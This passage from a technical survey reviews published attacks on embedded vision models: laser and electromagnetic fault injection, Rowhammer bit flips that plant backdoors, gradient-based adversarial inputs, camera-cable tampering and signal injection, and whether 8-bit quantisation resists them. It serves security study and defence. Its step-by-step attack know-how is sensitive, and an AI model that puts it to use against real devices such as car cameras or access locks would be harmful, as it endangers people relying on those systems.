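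Attackers can make a device skip more than one instruction at a time. *Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports skips of several consecutive instructions, and *Experimental Analysis of the Laser-Induced Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports that a laser can skip an arbitrary number. Software that survives only a single skip may therefore offer little protection.

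A fault can alter data for a moment or for months. A laser fired during a memory read may change only the copy that reaches the processor, so the next read returns the right value. A flipped bit in the stored weights lasts until someone reloads the model. The attacker can leave after causing a lasting fault, but has to be present for every image if the faults are brief.

### Which bit changes

The damage from a flipped bit depends on the bit's place value. In the small classifier, the first "go" weight is 1, or 00000001 as an 8-bit integer. It multiplies an input of 6, and the other three products add up to 6, so the "go" score is 6w + 6 for a weight of w. The "stop" score stays at 18.

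| Bit flipped | New weight | "Go" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 | 0 | 6 | stop |
| Worth 2 | 3 | 24 | go |
| Worth 64 | 65 | 396 | go |
| Sign bit, worth −128 | −127 | −756 | stop |

Flipping any of the six bits worth 2 to 64 changes the answer. Flipping the sign bit changes the score the most, but in the wrong direction for an attacker who wants "go". The same flip in the first "stop" weight would lower "stop" from 18 to −750 and let "go" win. An attacker therefore has to choose both the bit and the weight. In a real model, where 8-bit weights use most of their range, flipping the lowest bit usually matters much less than it does here.

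### Lasers and pulses on microcontrollers

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, attacked the weights of small 8-bit models on a Cortex-M3. They milled away the chip's packaging and fired an infrared laser as the processor read weights from flash memory. The laser induced a current that added to the normal read current, so the chip read a 0 as a 1. It still read a 1 as a 1, and the weight stored in flash did not change.

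The largest model they attacked with the laser recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy and had 620 parameters, or 4,960 bits. To choose which bits to attack, the researchers adapted the Bit-Flip Attack, an earlier method that ranks bits by how strongly each affects the model's error, changes the most harmful one, and repeats the search. In simulation, the adapted method selected the sign bits of one group of weights. When the researchers aimed the laser at those bits, changing five cut accuracy to 39% and changing ten cut it to 25%, close to the simulated results. Further faults did not lower accuracy any more.

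The researchers tested the chip as security evaluators. They had full knowledge of the model and used a timing signal in its code to know when to fire the laser. The laser's position limited them to one weight in four, because the memory packs four weights into each 32-bit word. A second laser spot let them reach half the weights. Dumont and colleagues expect the main difficulty on other chips to be working out the layout of the flash memory, since larger models have been vulnerable to the Bit-Flip Attack in other work.

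In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (2023), Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues skipped single instructions on a Cortex-M4 running a model that sorted pictures of clothes into ten classes. The 8-bit model had 70,914 parameters and, without faults, classified 77% of the 100 test images correctly. In one attack, they skipped the instruction that sends the processor back to compute the next of the first layer's 32 filters, which ended the loop early. Accuracy barely changed if the loop ended at the 17th filter or later, but fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, if it ended at the first.

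Skipping the first layer also made the device repeat its answer to the previous image, because the layer's old results were still in memory. Gaine and colleagues point out that an unauthorised person could exploit this by following an authorised one through a check. After the next normal inference, the only trace of the fault is an unusually short processing time. Clearing the memory between images would prevent the repeated answer.

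They also corrupted the bias of single neurons in a later layer. Across the four neurons they report, accuracy fell to 26–41% with the laser and 35–56% with electromagnetic pulses. A fault in the first neuron made the model classify about half the images as "T-shirt". Faults in the same layer's activation function lowered accuracy less, to 74% with the laser and 61% with the pulses.

The last step of inference is another efficient target. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack by Fukuda and colleagues on the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. A clock glitch ended the function's loop after the first class, so the model assigned every image to that class. In *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025), a single glitch made an accelerator on an FPGA skip the correct class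 when selecting the highest score. The attacker could choose which class to exclude but not which one would replace it.

### A commercial accelerator

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB device with a chip for running vision models. Bhasin and colleagues attacked it with electromagnetic pulses in 2025 without knowing its internal design, and 21% of their injections succeeded, according to Hommes and colleagues. That experiment used several pulses in a row on a small network.

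In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested single pulses on three larger networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They removed the stick's case, mounted the coil on a converted 3D printer and used about 16,000 trials to search for sensitive spots. They then ran 256 trials per network at one of those spots, with 512 images per trial. They sent the pulse either one second before inference began or one second after.

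| Network | Pulse | No change | Small change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Before inference | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Before inference | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Before inference | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

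In 18% to 31% of trials, accuracy dropped below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. The stick kept returning answers and reported no error. Reloading restored normal accuracy every time, so the pulse probably corrupted the loaded model or its settings without damaging the chip.

Pulses sent before inference are more worrying because they require no precise timing. An attacker could disturb an idle device and leave, and the device would misclassify images from then on. Checking the weights when they are loaded would miss the damage.

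The position of the coil mattered far more than the timing. In a scan of 2,750 random positions with the pulse sent before inference, only three produced a clear collapse. An attacker could search for a good position on a purchased copy, but Kučerák and colleagues had only one stick and do not claim that another would have its sensitive spots in the same place. They also ran no matching series without pulses, so some of the collapses could have had another cause, though this is unlikely because they clustered closely around particular spots.

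The attacker also had little control over which wrong answer the model gave. The researchers recorded the full output for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the stick gave every image the same class, but that class varied between collapses even though the pulse settings stayed the same. An attacker could therefore disable a camera's classifier this way, but could not make it accept a chosen person.

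### The same pulse on different number formats

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) examined whether the number format of a model's weights affects how much damage a fault does. They stored weights from four image networks in a 4-megabyte memory chip, using 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. After a single electromagnetic pulse, they read the weights back and ran the damaged models on a desktop graphics card. The pulse changed an average of 6.0% to 7.5% of the bits in each format, so differences in accuracy came mainly from how those changes altered the weights' values.

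The floating-point models lost almost all their accuracy. Some bits of a floating-point number form an exponent, which sets its scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a 32-bit 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In one block of ResNet-18, weights that had ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 spread to about ±3.4 × 10³⁸. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights became "not a number", a code for an invalid result that makes any sum including it invalid too.

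The integer models generally did much better. The 8-bit version of VGG-11 stayed at around 70% accuracy, close to its undamaged level of 68.2%. An 8-bit weight cannot leave the range from −128 to 127, which limits the harm any one fault can do.

This pulse may also have done unusually little damage to integer weights. In the 8-bit models, about 7% of bytes ended up as 11111110 or 11111111. In the signed format that Breier and colleagues describe, these bytes stand for −2 and −1, although the team treats them as the largest possible weights. Setting a weight that close to zero often does little harm. Dumont and colleagues, who chose which bits to fault, crippled an 8-bit model with only five, though their model was tiny. The comparison supports 8-bit weights as protection against crude pulses, but not against an attacker who can pick the bits.

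### Rowhammer attacks on weights

Rowhammer can flip individual bits without a laser, but most of the evidence comes from simulations and ordinary computers. Breier and colleagues cite simulations in which one chosen flip made a 32-bit floating-point model lose more than 90% of its accuracy, while about 13 flips reduced the accuracy of integer models to almost zero. Dumont and colleagues cite two attacks on real machines. DeepHammer (2020) damaged a model's weights on a computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor, and DeepSteal (2022) used Rowhammer on an Intel i5 machine to infer weights and train a copy of the model.

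Bit flips can also plant a backdoor that leaves normal accuracy almost unchanged. One flip can be enough if the altered weight multiplies an activation that is nearly always zero. Suppose the small classifier had a fifth input that was 0 for ordinary images, and that this input's weight for "go" was also 0. Flipping the bit worth 64 would raise the weight to 64 without changing the scores of ordinary images. If a mark in the scene then raised the input to 1, "go" would gain 64 points and win.

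Hommes and colleagues trace this line of research from TBT, the first method to plant a backdoor in a model already in use, to ProFlip, which needed fewer bit flips. They also describe OneFlip and SoleFlip, two recent single-bit attacks that alter the weights while the model loads. They name no edge device on which either attack has worked. The machines they identify for Rowhammer attacks on models are Intel computers and graphics processors.

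Rowhammer mostly does not apply to microcontrollers, because it requires DRAM, as Dumont and colleagues note, and microcontrollers usually keep weights in flash and intermediate results in SRAM. Phones and car computers have DRAM, and Breier and Hou list successful Rowhammer attacks on smartphones, though not against neural networks. A single-bit backdoor on such a device is plausible but still needs a demonstration.

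### Access, cost and reliability

The equipment prices below come mainly from Breier and Hou and date from 2022.

| Method | Access needed | Equipment | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip | Wires on the power supply line | From about $30 | Affects much of the chip at once |
| Clock disturbance | Control of the clock signal | Under $130 | Generally fails on chips with an internal clock |
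| Electromagnetic pulse | Coil very close to the chip | About $3,300 for a pulse generator, $30,000 for a full bench | Often freezes the device |
| Laser | Exposed silicon | Under $500 home-made, about $100,000 for a full bench | Opening the chip can destroy it |
| Rowhammer | Ability to run code on a device with DRAM | An ordinary computer | Cannot attack memory other than DRAM |

Lasers gave the most predictable results in Gaine and colleagues' tests, matching the simulations more closely than electromagnetic pulses did and causing fewer crashes. But pulses leave the chip's packaging intact, so they are more practical against a device that has to keep working afterwards.

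Even with cheap equipment, the attack takes preparation. On both microcontrollers, the researchers added code that signalled when to fire. An attacker with an unmodified device would have to work out the timing from outside. Gaine and colleagues suggest monitoring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, since the repeated loops of a neural network have a recognisable pattern, but they did not test this.

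Huckelberry and colleagues rate the severity of fault injection at 5.7 out of 10, above their score for adversarial inputs and model backdoors. The score is higher because a fault can also stop the device from working, as it did in 12% to 40% of trials on the Intel stick.

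## Adversarial inputs and tampering on the way from sensor to model

An adversarial input, unlike a trojan or an injected fault, leaves the model and the chip working as built. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) write such an input as x′ = x + δ, where x is an ordinary input and the perturbation δ is chosen so that the model's answer F(x′) differs from F(x). The correct answer must be the same for both inputs, because a model that answers "go" after someone has replaced a stop sign with a go sign has made no mistake.

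Random noise can also cause errors, but nobody chooses it, and most noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation does no harm. An unfamiliar input, such as a sign half covered in snow, may cause an error because the model's training data contained nothing similar. A trigger pattern is easier to mistake for an adversarial input, because both can be a small printed square. The attacker first alters the model or the chip to respond to the trigger, so almost any mark can serve as one, and it normally has no effect on a clean device. An adversarial input requires the attacker to find a pattern that already causes errors in the unaltered model.

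### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker can run a similar calculation with the weights fixed, and adjust the input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y))

L is the loss, F(x) is the model's output and y is the correct class. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding input value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer uses that class as y and subtracts the change, which lowers the loss for that class.

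In the small classifier, the "stop" weights minus the "go" weights are (1, −1, −2, 2). Multiplying each difference by the matching input in (6, 4, 3, 5) and adding the products gives 6, so "stop" leads "go" by 6. To shrink the lead, the attacker lowers the first and fourth inputs and raises the second and third.

| Change to each value (ε) | Inputs | "Stop" score | "Go" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
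| 0 | (6, 4, 3, 5) | 18 | 12 | stop |
| 1 | (5, 5, 4, 4) | 15 | 15 | tie |
| 2 | (4, 6, 5, 3) | 12 | 18 | go |

Each unit of change lowers the lead by 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. If a coin toss decided whether each value rose or fell by 2, "go" would win in only 3 of the 16 possible combinations.

Chosen changes have a greater effect than random ones, and the gap widens as the number of inputs grows. In a linear model whose weights are all the same size, the effects of n chosen changes add up in proportion to n, while random ones partly cancel and typically add up in proportion to √n. A colour image of 120 × 120 pixels has 43,200 values, so in such a model a chosen perturbation would have about 208 times the effect of typical random noise of the same size. A change too faint for a person to notice can therefore be enough to change the model's output.

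Projected gradient descent repeats the step and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(F(xₜ), y)))

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, α is the size of one step, and the gradient is taken at xₜ. If a value is more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. With α = 1 and ε = 2, two steps take the small classifier's inputs to (4, 6, 5, 3), and Π cancels any further movement.

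Repetition does not help here because the gradient of this classifier always points the same way. In a real network, neurons switch between zero and positive outputs as the input changes, so the best direction changes too. Paul and Zuzak note that the repeated method is generally more effective against robust models but takes more computation. They also describe the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that still produces the wrong answer and takes even more computation.

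All these methods can produce a separate perturbation for every image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) builds one by taking small gradient steps on one sample image after another, updating a single δ throughout. The attacker can compute the pattern in advance, so the device that delivers the attack only has to add it to each frame.

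### An attacker without the weights

Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, but an attacker who can only use the device can estimate the gradient from its answers. Suppose the small classifier reports its scores. Raising the first input from 6 to 7 increases the lead of "stop" from 6 to 7, so the first weight difference is 1. Three more queries reveal the other differences.

The same approach would take more than 43,000 queries for one step on a 120 × 120 colour image, so an attacker has reason to restrict the search. In *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, Liu, He and colleagues (2023) add only a few strips of light to the picture. According to Wu and colleagues, the attack finds the strips by local search, trying small changes and keeping those that help. A lock that only opens or stays shut reveals less per query than a device that reports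 scores, but an attacker who buys an identical lock can query it as often as they like.

An attacker can also train a surrogate model on the device's outputs and run a gradient attack on the copy. The resulting input may also fool the original, because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. Information leaked by the hardware can make the copy more accurate. How often attacks transfer between models varies widely, which matters most for products whose software is secret.

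### Printed patches and commercial cars

An attacker who cannot alter the image data directly has to change the scene in front of the camera. Faint perturbations rarely survive printing and photography, so physical attacks usually concentrate a strong pattern in a small patch. The patch will be photographed from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker optimises its average effect over many simulated views. The attacker can also add constraints that favour colours a printer can reproduce.

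Patches can tolerate a lot of movement, at least in simulation. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, placed a 6 × 6 patch on 32 × 32 images, covering 3.5% of each image. It fooled a full-precision network 86.4% of the time, and 83.0% of the time after a 30-degree rotation. The rates were only slightly lower on an 8-bit version of the network. Attacks can be much less effective on the road. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which a vehicle misread altered signs only when they were within half a metre of the camera and at particular angles.

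In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published patch attacks meant to hide a sign from a detector and tested them on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Because the cars' software is secret, they prepared each attack on two surrogate models. They put the patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs and drove towards them at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright afternoon light. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign to the driver.

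Only one of the cars recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car. The researchers ran each three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between models. The two successful attacks had reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, so success on academic models was a poor predictor of success on commercial ones.

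Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is that the cars remember signs. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second and then hidden for a minute still counted as present when the car drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it works at all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign. If the fake has a 10% chance of being detected at each of the ten moments, the car detects it at least once 65% of the time.

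When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. But memory can't fully explain the road results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed has it.

The low speed may also have helped the cars. The runs began about 50 metres from the sign, which takes 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph but under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the detectors had many more chances to detect it than they would in traffic. With three runs per combination, the experiment could also have missed attacks that work only occasionally. It is still good evidence both that patches don't work on cars in general and that at least one popular model had a reliable weakness.

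### Tampering with the camera connection

An attacker who can alter the image after the camera has captured it does not have to account for angle, distance or light. The link between an image sensor and its processor usually follows a standard called MIPI CSI-2. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that the standard link has no encryption or authentication, so the processor accepts any correctly formatted signal as coming from its own camera. Commercially available adapters can feed video from another source into the link.

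Wu and colleagues placed a small computer between a USB camera and an object detector. The computer added a universal perturbation to each frame and appeared to the detector as an ordinary camera. This attack requires physical access to the cable but no access to the operating system. The researchers also needed full knowledge of the model to prepare the perturbation.

They tested the perturbation on video from a driving simulator. After 100 rounds of optimisation on footage from one simulated map, it made the detector report an average of 346 objects on that map and between 25 and 100 on six others. On every map, at most 11% of the detections matched those made without the attack. Calculating a new perturbation for each frame required a desktop graphics card and ran at about 12 frames a second, so the universal perturbation is the practical choice for a small board hidden on a cable.

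Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023) left the camera connected and overwrote part of its signal. In *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, they coupled an attack device to the camera's MIPI lines. The device drew a mark at a fixed position in the top left corner of the picture and had no effect on the image when switched off. The mark triggered a backdoor that the researchers had already planted in a road-sign classifier. The classifier had 91% accuracy on clean images, and the attack succeeded 83% of the time. The researchers suggest that someone could leave such a device in a shared car and activate it by radio after returning the car.

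The same method works on a model without a backdoor, in which case the disturbance is an adversarial input. In *Adversarial Examples Created by Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*, Oyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) calculated in advance where to disturb the image of a chosen traffic sign. In simulation, changing 5.2% to 5.5% of the image was enough to produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The attack also fooled a classifier running on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The equipment was much the same as in the backdoor experiment.

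In some vehicles, an attacker may not need to touch the cable, because the camera sends its images over an internal computer network. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, assume that the attacker has remotely taken over another computer on that network. They wrote a tool that inserts a stop sign or a red light into the video, so that the driver-assistance system will stop the car safely for a thief. The tool worked against the camera protocol in their test car, a Kia Niro. They ran a standard object detector on the frames in place of the car's own software, and it recognised the fake signs.

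In this attack, the detector correctly finds a stop sign in the frame, but there is no such sign on the road. Peri and Wool also argue that a second sensor would not prevent the stop, because driver-assistance systems tend to act on a confident warning from any one sensor. A second sensor may therefore protect better against attacks that hide a real sign than against those that insert a fake one.

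One proposed defence is for the camera to change the width of its frames at random, by a few pixels each time. The pixels are sent row by row, so a patch prepared for the wrong width shifts further sideways with every row. An error of 6 pixels would slant a sign 50 rows high by about 300 pixels. Against this defence, the best attack kept a stop sign visible for 0.2 seconds, with a success probability of 0.2%, while stopping the car takes about 2.5 seconds. The result assumes that the attacker can't read the commands that set the width.

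### Electromagnetic interference

A camera cable can pick up radio signals like an antenna, so a nearby attacker can add interference to the image signal without touching the device. According to *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (2024), the method requires neither a line of sight nor precise timing, unlike attacks with lasers or ultrasound. The attacker must use a frequency that the cable picks up well.

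The effect of electromagnetic signal injection depends on the type of sensor. Researchers have drawn chosen patterns into images from CCD sensors, which remain common in scientific and industrial cameras. CMOS sensors, the usual type in cheaper cameras, are harder to control, and most attacks on them produce coloured stripes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, covered images from a CMOS camera with translucent red, green and blue bands. They used a 3-watt amplifier and an antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable.

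The camera filmed 93 street scenes on a screen, with and without interference. The researchers then ran six object detectors on the images and measured recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds.

| Detector | Recall without interference | Recall with interference |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5nu | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv8n | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv10n | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| YOLO11n | 70.9% | 55.0% |
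| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% |

The four YOLO models, which are small enough for edge devices, lost 16 to 21 percentage points. The two larger models lost 4 points or less. With the interference, YOLOv8n missed more objects, but the share of its detections that were correct rose from 73.6% to 81.0%. The bands cross the whole picture, and the attacker in the experiment could not choose which object would disappear. The camera was also attached to a bare development board, which is probably an easier target than a shielded car camera.

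More recent work targets finished products. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes an attack through a closed, modern imaging device, using a single frequency not optimised for the model. *CamPI* instead injects a signal into the camera's power supply to create stripes in its images. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) finds no existing detector for such attacks that is reliable, lightweight and usable without extra hardware.

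### Sound and light

Some cameras have a stabiliser that uses a motion sensor to compensate for shaking. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues disturbed this sensor with sound, so the stabiliser corrected for movement that had not happened and blurred the picture from a stationary camera. The attacker does not have to touch the camera, but the right kind of sound must reach it. With suitable blur, the researchers could hide objects, create false ones or change how a detector labelled them, and they report that the attack worked against four academic detectors. Cameras without such a stabiliser are not exposed to this attack.

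An attacker can also use light to add an adversarial pattern to an image. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. If a lamp flickers, some rows come out brighter than others and the picture has stripes. A camera that takes 1/30 of a second to record all its rows would capture about 33 cycles of a lamp flickering 1,000 times a second, but a person would see steady light.

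*Invisible Perturbations* (2021) reports targeted success rates of up to 84% with LEDs controlled in this way. The attacker has to light the object but leaves no mark on it. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea to road signs, using a nearby LED that looks like ordinary lighting. The attack is harder against a moving car because the stripes have to stay effective from frame to frame as the car approaches.

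An attacker can also aim light at the lens. In *GhostImage* (2020), a projector produced a false image of a stop sign inside the camera, which a standard detector detected as a stop sign. The projector needs a clear line of sight to the lens, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the detection algorithm, which made the attack more efficient. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, is also vulnerable to false light. Wang and colleagues list several published attacks that spoof or jam it.

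### Is a chip on the camera cable a hardware attack or an input attack?

An attacker who opens a camera's case can fit a small chip to the cable and use it to add a universal perturbation to every frame. This is a hardware attack if classified by point of entry, because the attacker has added a component to the device. Isakov and colleagues, who sort attacks by level of access, would group it with probing of the circuit board, whereas they would group a sticker on a road sign with use of the normal sensor. But the chip is an input attack if classified by what the attacker alters, because the model and the accelerator correctly process the false pixels they receive, just as they would process a picture of the sticker.

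Other attacks are just as hard to classify. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker on the lens that makes a classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most viewpoints. The attacker has altered the device but not its electronics. In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), Sadi, Talukder and colleagues use malware or a trojan to add the perturbation inside the accelerator, after any software that checks incoming images has approved them. They demonstrated this in simulation.

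| Attack | Point of entry | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a road sign | Scene | Input |
| Sticker on the lens | Outside of the device | Input |
| Interference with the camera's signal | Space near the device | Input |
| Chip on the camera cable | Device hardware | Input |
| Perturbation added inside the accelerator | Malware or the accelerator's circuit | Data already inside the accelerator |
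| Laser fault in a weight | Device hardware | Model |

Wu and colleagues avoid the choice by making "hardware attacks" a separate category, alongside physical attacks on the scene and digital attacks on the pixels. Both ways of classifying the chip are useful to a defender. The point of entry determines who could have carried out the attack, in this case someone with access to the inside of the device. What the attacker alters determines which tests can detect the attack. An investigator who feeds stored images directly to the processor will get correct answers, because the images bypass the chip on the cable. A perturbation added in the accelerator would still affect those answers if it were active during the test.

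The chip is also a hardware trojan only if someone installs it before the device's first use. Wu and colleagues suggest that a camera manufacturer could build the perturbation into its products. A hidden circuit of that kind would meet the definition, but not if a dishonest customer of a car-sharing service added it after the device was already in use.

The distinction also affects where a cryptographic signature can help. *Signing Right Away* warns that if the processor signs images after they have crossed the cable, a forged video gets a genuine signature. If the sensor signs images before they leave, the processor can detect if a chip on the cable has altered them. But the sensor would also sign an accurate picture of an adversarial patch, or an image that interference had distorted before the sensor digitized it.

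## Whether low-precision arithmetic protects embedded models

Several researchers have suggested that computing with 8-bit integers, as many edge devices do, makes a model harder to fool with adversarial inputs. Rounding might erase a small perturbation before it reaches the output. It also turns the model's smooth response into a series of steps, so an attacker may find no gradient to follow. Adversarial inputs prepared on a full-precision copy might also fail on the 8-bit version, whose weights differ slightly. If all this held in practice, manufacturers would gain some security from a change they make anyway.

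### What rounding removes and what it enlarges

Rounding can erase an attacker's change to an activation or enlarge it. Suppose a layer stores its activations as integers with a scale of 0.1, so that 0.52 becomes 5. Raising the activation by 0.02, to 0.54, has no effect, because 0.54 also becomes 5. Raising it by 0.04, to 0.56, changes the integer to 6, so the next layer receives a change of 0.1, two and a half times what the attacker added. If that layer adds up 20 activations that have all moved this way, each with a weight of 0.5, its output rises by 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1, or ten steps of 0.1. Without rounding, it would rise by only 0.4. Researchers call this effect quantisation shift.

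Activations in a real layer can lie anywhere between two rounding points. If they are evenly spread, adding 0.04 makes about 40% of them round to the next point, 0.1 higher. About 8 of the 20 activations would then change, and the next layer's output would rise by 0.4, the same as without rounding. Rounding inside the network therefore concentrates a perturbation in fewer activations but does not, on average, make it smaller.

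A camera normally delivers pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the model's input keeps those 256 levels, rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. But attackers commonly change each value by up to 8 levels, written as ε = 8/255, and rounding removes almost none of a change that large.

The results in *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) are consistent with this. Costa and Pinto tested three small image classifiers of the kind that run on microcontrollers. One sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, one detected whether a person was in the image, and one identified diseases of coffee plants. The 8-bit versions classified 87.5%, 91.0% and 97.0% of unaltered images correctly, all within one percentage point of the floating-point versions. They tuned ten attacks to push the floating-point models' accuracy below random guessing, then tried the resulting images on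 the 16-bit and 8-bit versions.

The table gives the models' CIFAR-10 accuracy under four of these attacks. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. One of the two Carlini-Wagner attacks limits the total change to the image, and the other limits the largest change to any one value. AutoAttack combines several methods, including an improved form of projected gradient descent. The second column converts the reported size of each perturbation into a typical change per colour value, assuming that the models' inputs ran from 0 to 1.

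| Attack | Typical change, in pixel levels | Floating point | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, total change | 0.4 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change | 1.2 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

The 8-bit model withstood the two attacks that typically changed the input by less than half a level, but collapsed under the two that made larger changes. An attacker could therefore overcome this protection with a change of about one level, which is still far too faint for a person to see.

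Rounding the pixels can't explain the 16-bit column, because 16-bit steps are 256 times finer. DeepFool probably loses effectiveness there because it stops as soon as the model's answer changes. Its images end up just across the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Even a slight shift in that boundary can put many of them back on the correct side. An attacker can avoid this by pushing the images a little further past the boundary.

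### Gradient masking

Quantisation can also hide adversarial inputs from the attacker's search. Suppose the small classifier rounds its inputs to whole numbers, and an attacker tries to estimate the gradient by raising the first input slightly. Going from 6.0 to 6.1 changes nothing, so the estimate is zero. Going from 6.45 to 6.55 changes the rounded value from 6 to 7 and increases the lead of "stop" by 1, so the estimate is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, when the true gradient is 1. Neither estimate helps the attacker much, but the adversarial input from the previous section, (4, 6, 5, 3), still makes the device answer "go". When an attack fails because its gradient estimates are wrong, even though adversarial inputs exist nearby, the effect is called gradient masking.

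Costa and Pinto estimated gradients for their CIFAR-10 models by making small changes to the input. On average, 70.2% of the gradient entries were zero for the floating-point model, 72.7% for the 16-bit model and 88.2% for the 8-bit model. When Costa and Pinto ran ZOO, an attack that relies on such estimates, directly on the 8-bit model, it did not change the images, and accuracy stayed at 87.5%. But images that ZOO had prepared on the floating-point model cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 39.6%.

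The Square Attack adds random squares to the image and keeps those that increase the model's error, without calculating a gradient. Like gradient-based attacks, it gets little guidance if small changes to the image don't change the model's scores. One version run directly on the 8-bit model left accuracy at 82.3%, but images made by running the same attack on the floating-point model lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy to 29.9%. A tester who tried only the direct attack would have concluded that the 8-bit model was robust.

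The Boundary Attack uses only the model's final answer. It starts with a heavily altered image that the model gets wrong, then moves the image back towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. The attack cut accuracy to 6.5% on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model and 7.7% on the floating-point model. However, it needed a larger total change to the image for the 8-bit model, 1.38 compared with 0.19 for the floating-point model, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

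Costa and Pinto take larger distances like this as evidence that images lie further from the decision boundary in low-precision models, but their own transfer results suggest that the difference is smaller. AutoAttack's images had an average total change of 0.17 and reduced the same 8-bit model to 9.8% accuracy, so most images had an adversarial input much closer than the Boundary Attack's result implies. The steps in the model's response may have stopped the Boundary Attack from shrinking its perturbations further.

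Masking does not protect against an attacker who has the model file. The attacker can convert the integers back to floating-point numbers, calculate a gradient as usual and round the finished image. Costa and Pinto treat this as a transfer attack because the gradient comes from a slightly different model.

### Do adversarial inputs transfer to low-precision models?

The claim that adversarial examples transfer poorly between full-precision and quantised models goes back to *Impact of Low-Bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2019). The paper gives two reasons. Rounding can map an original value and its altered version to the same integer, and the gradients of the two models can point in different directions.

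In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that whether low precision protects a model depends on which surrogate model the attacker uses. They prepared perturbations of up to 16/255 on two networks of different depth, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and tested them on ImageNet photographs at six precisions. Guesmi and colleagues ran a similar comparison for adversarial patches, which they prepared on a full-precision model and tested on lower-precision versions of the same network. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

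| Attack prepared on | Target | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
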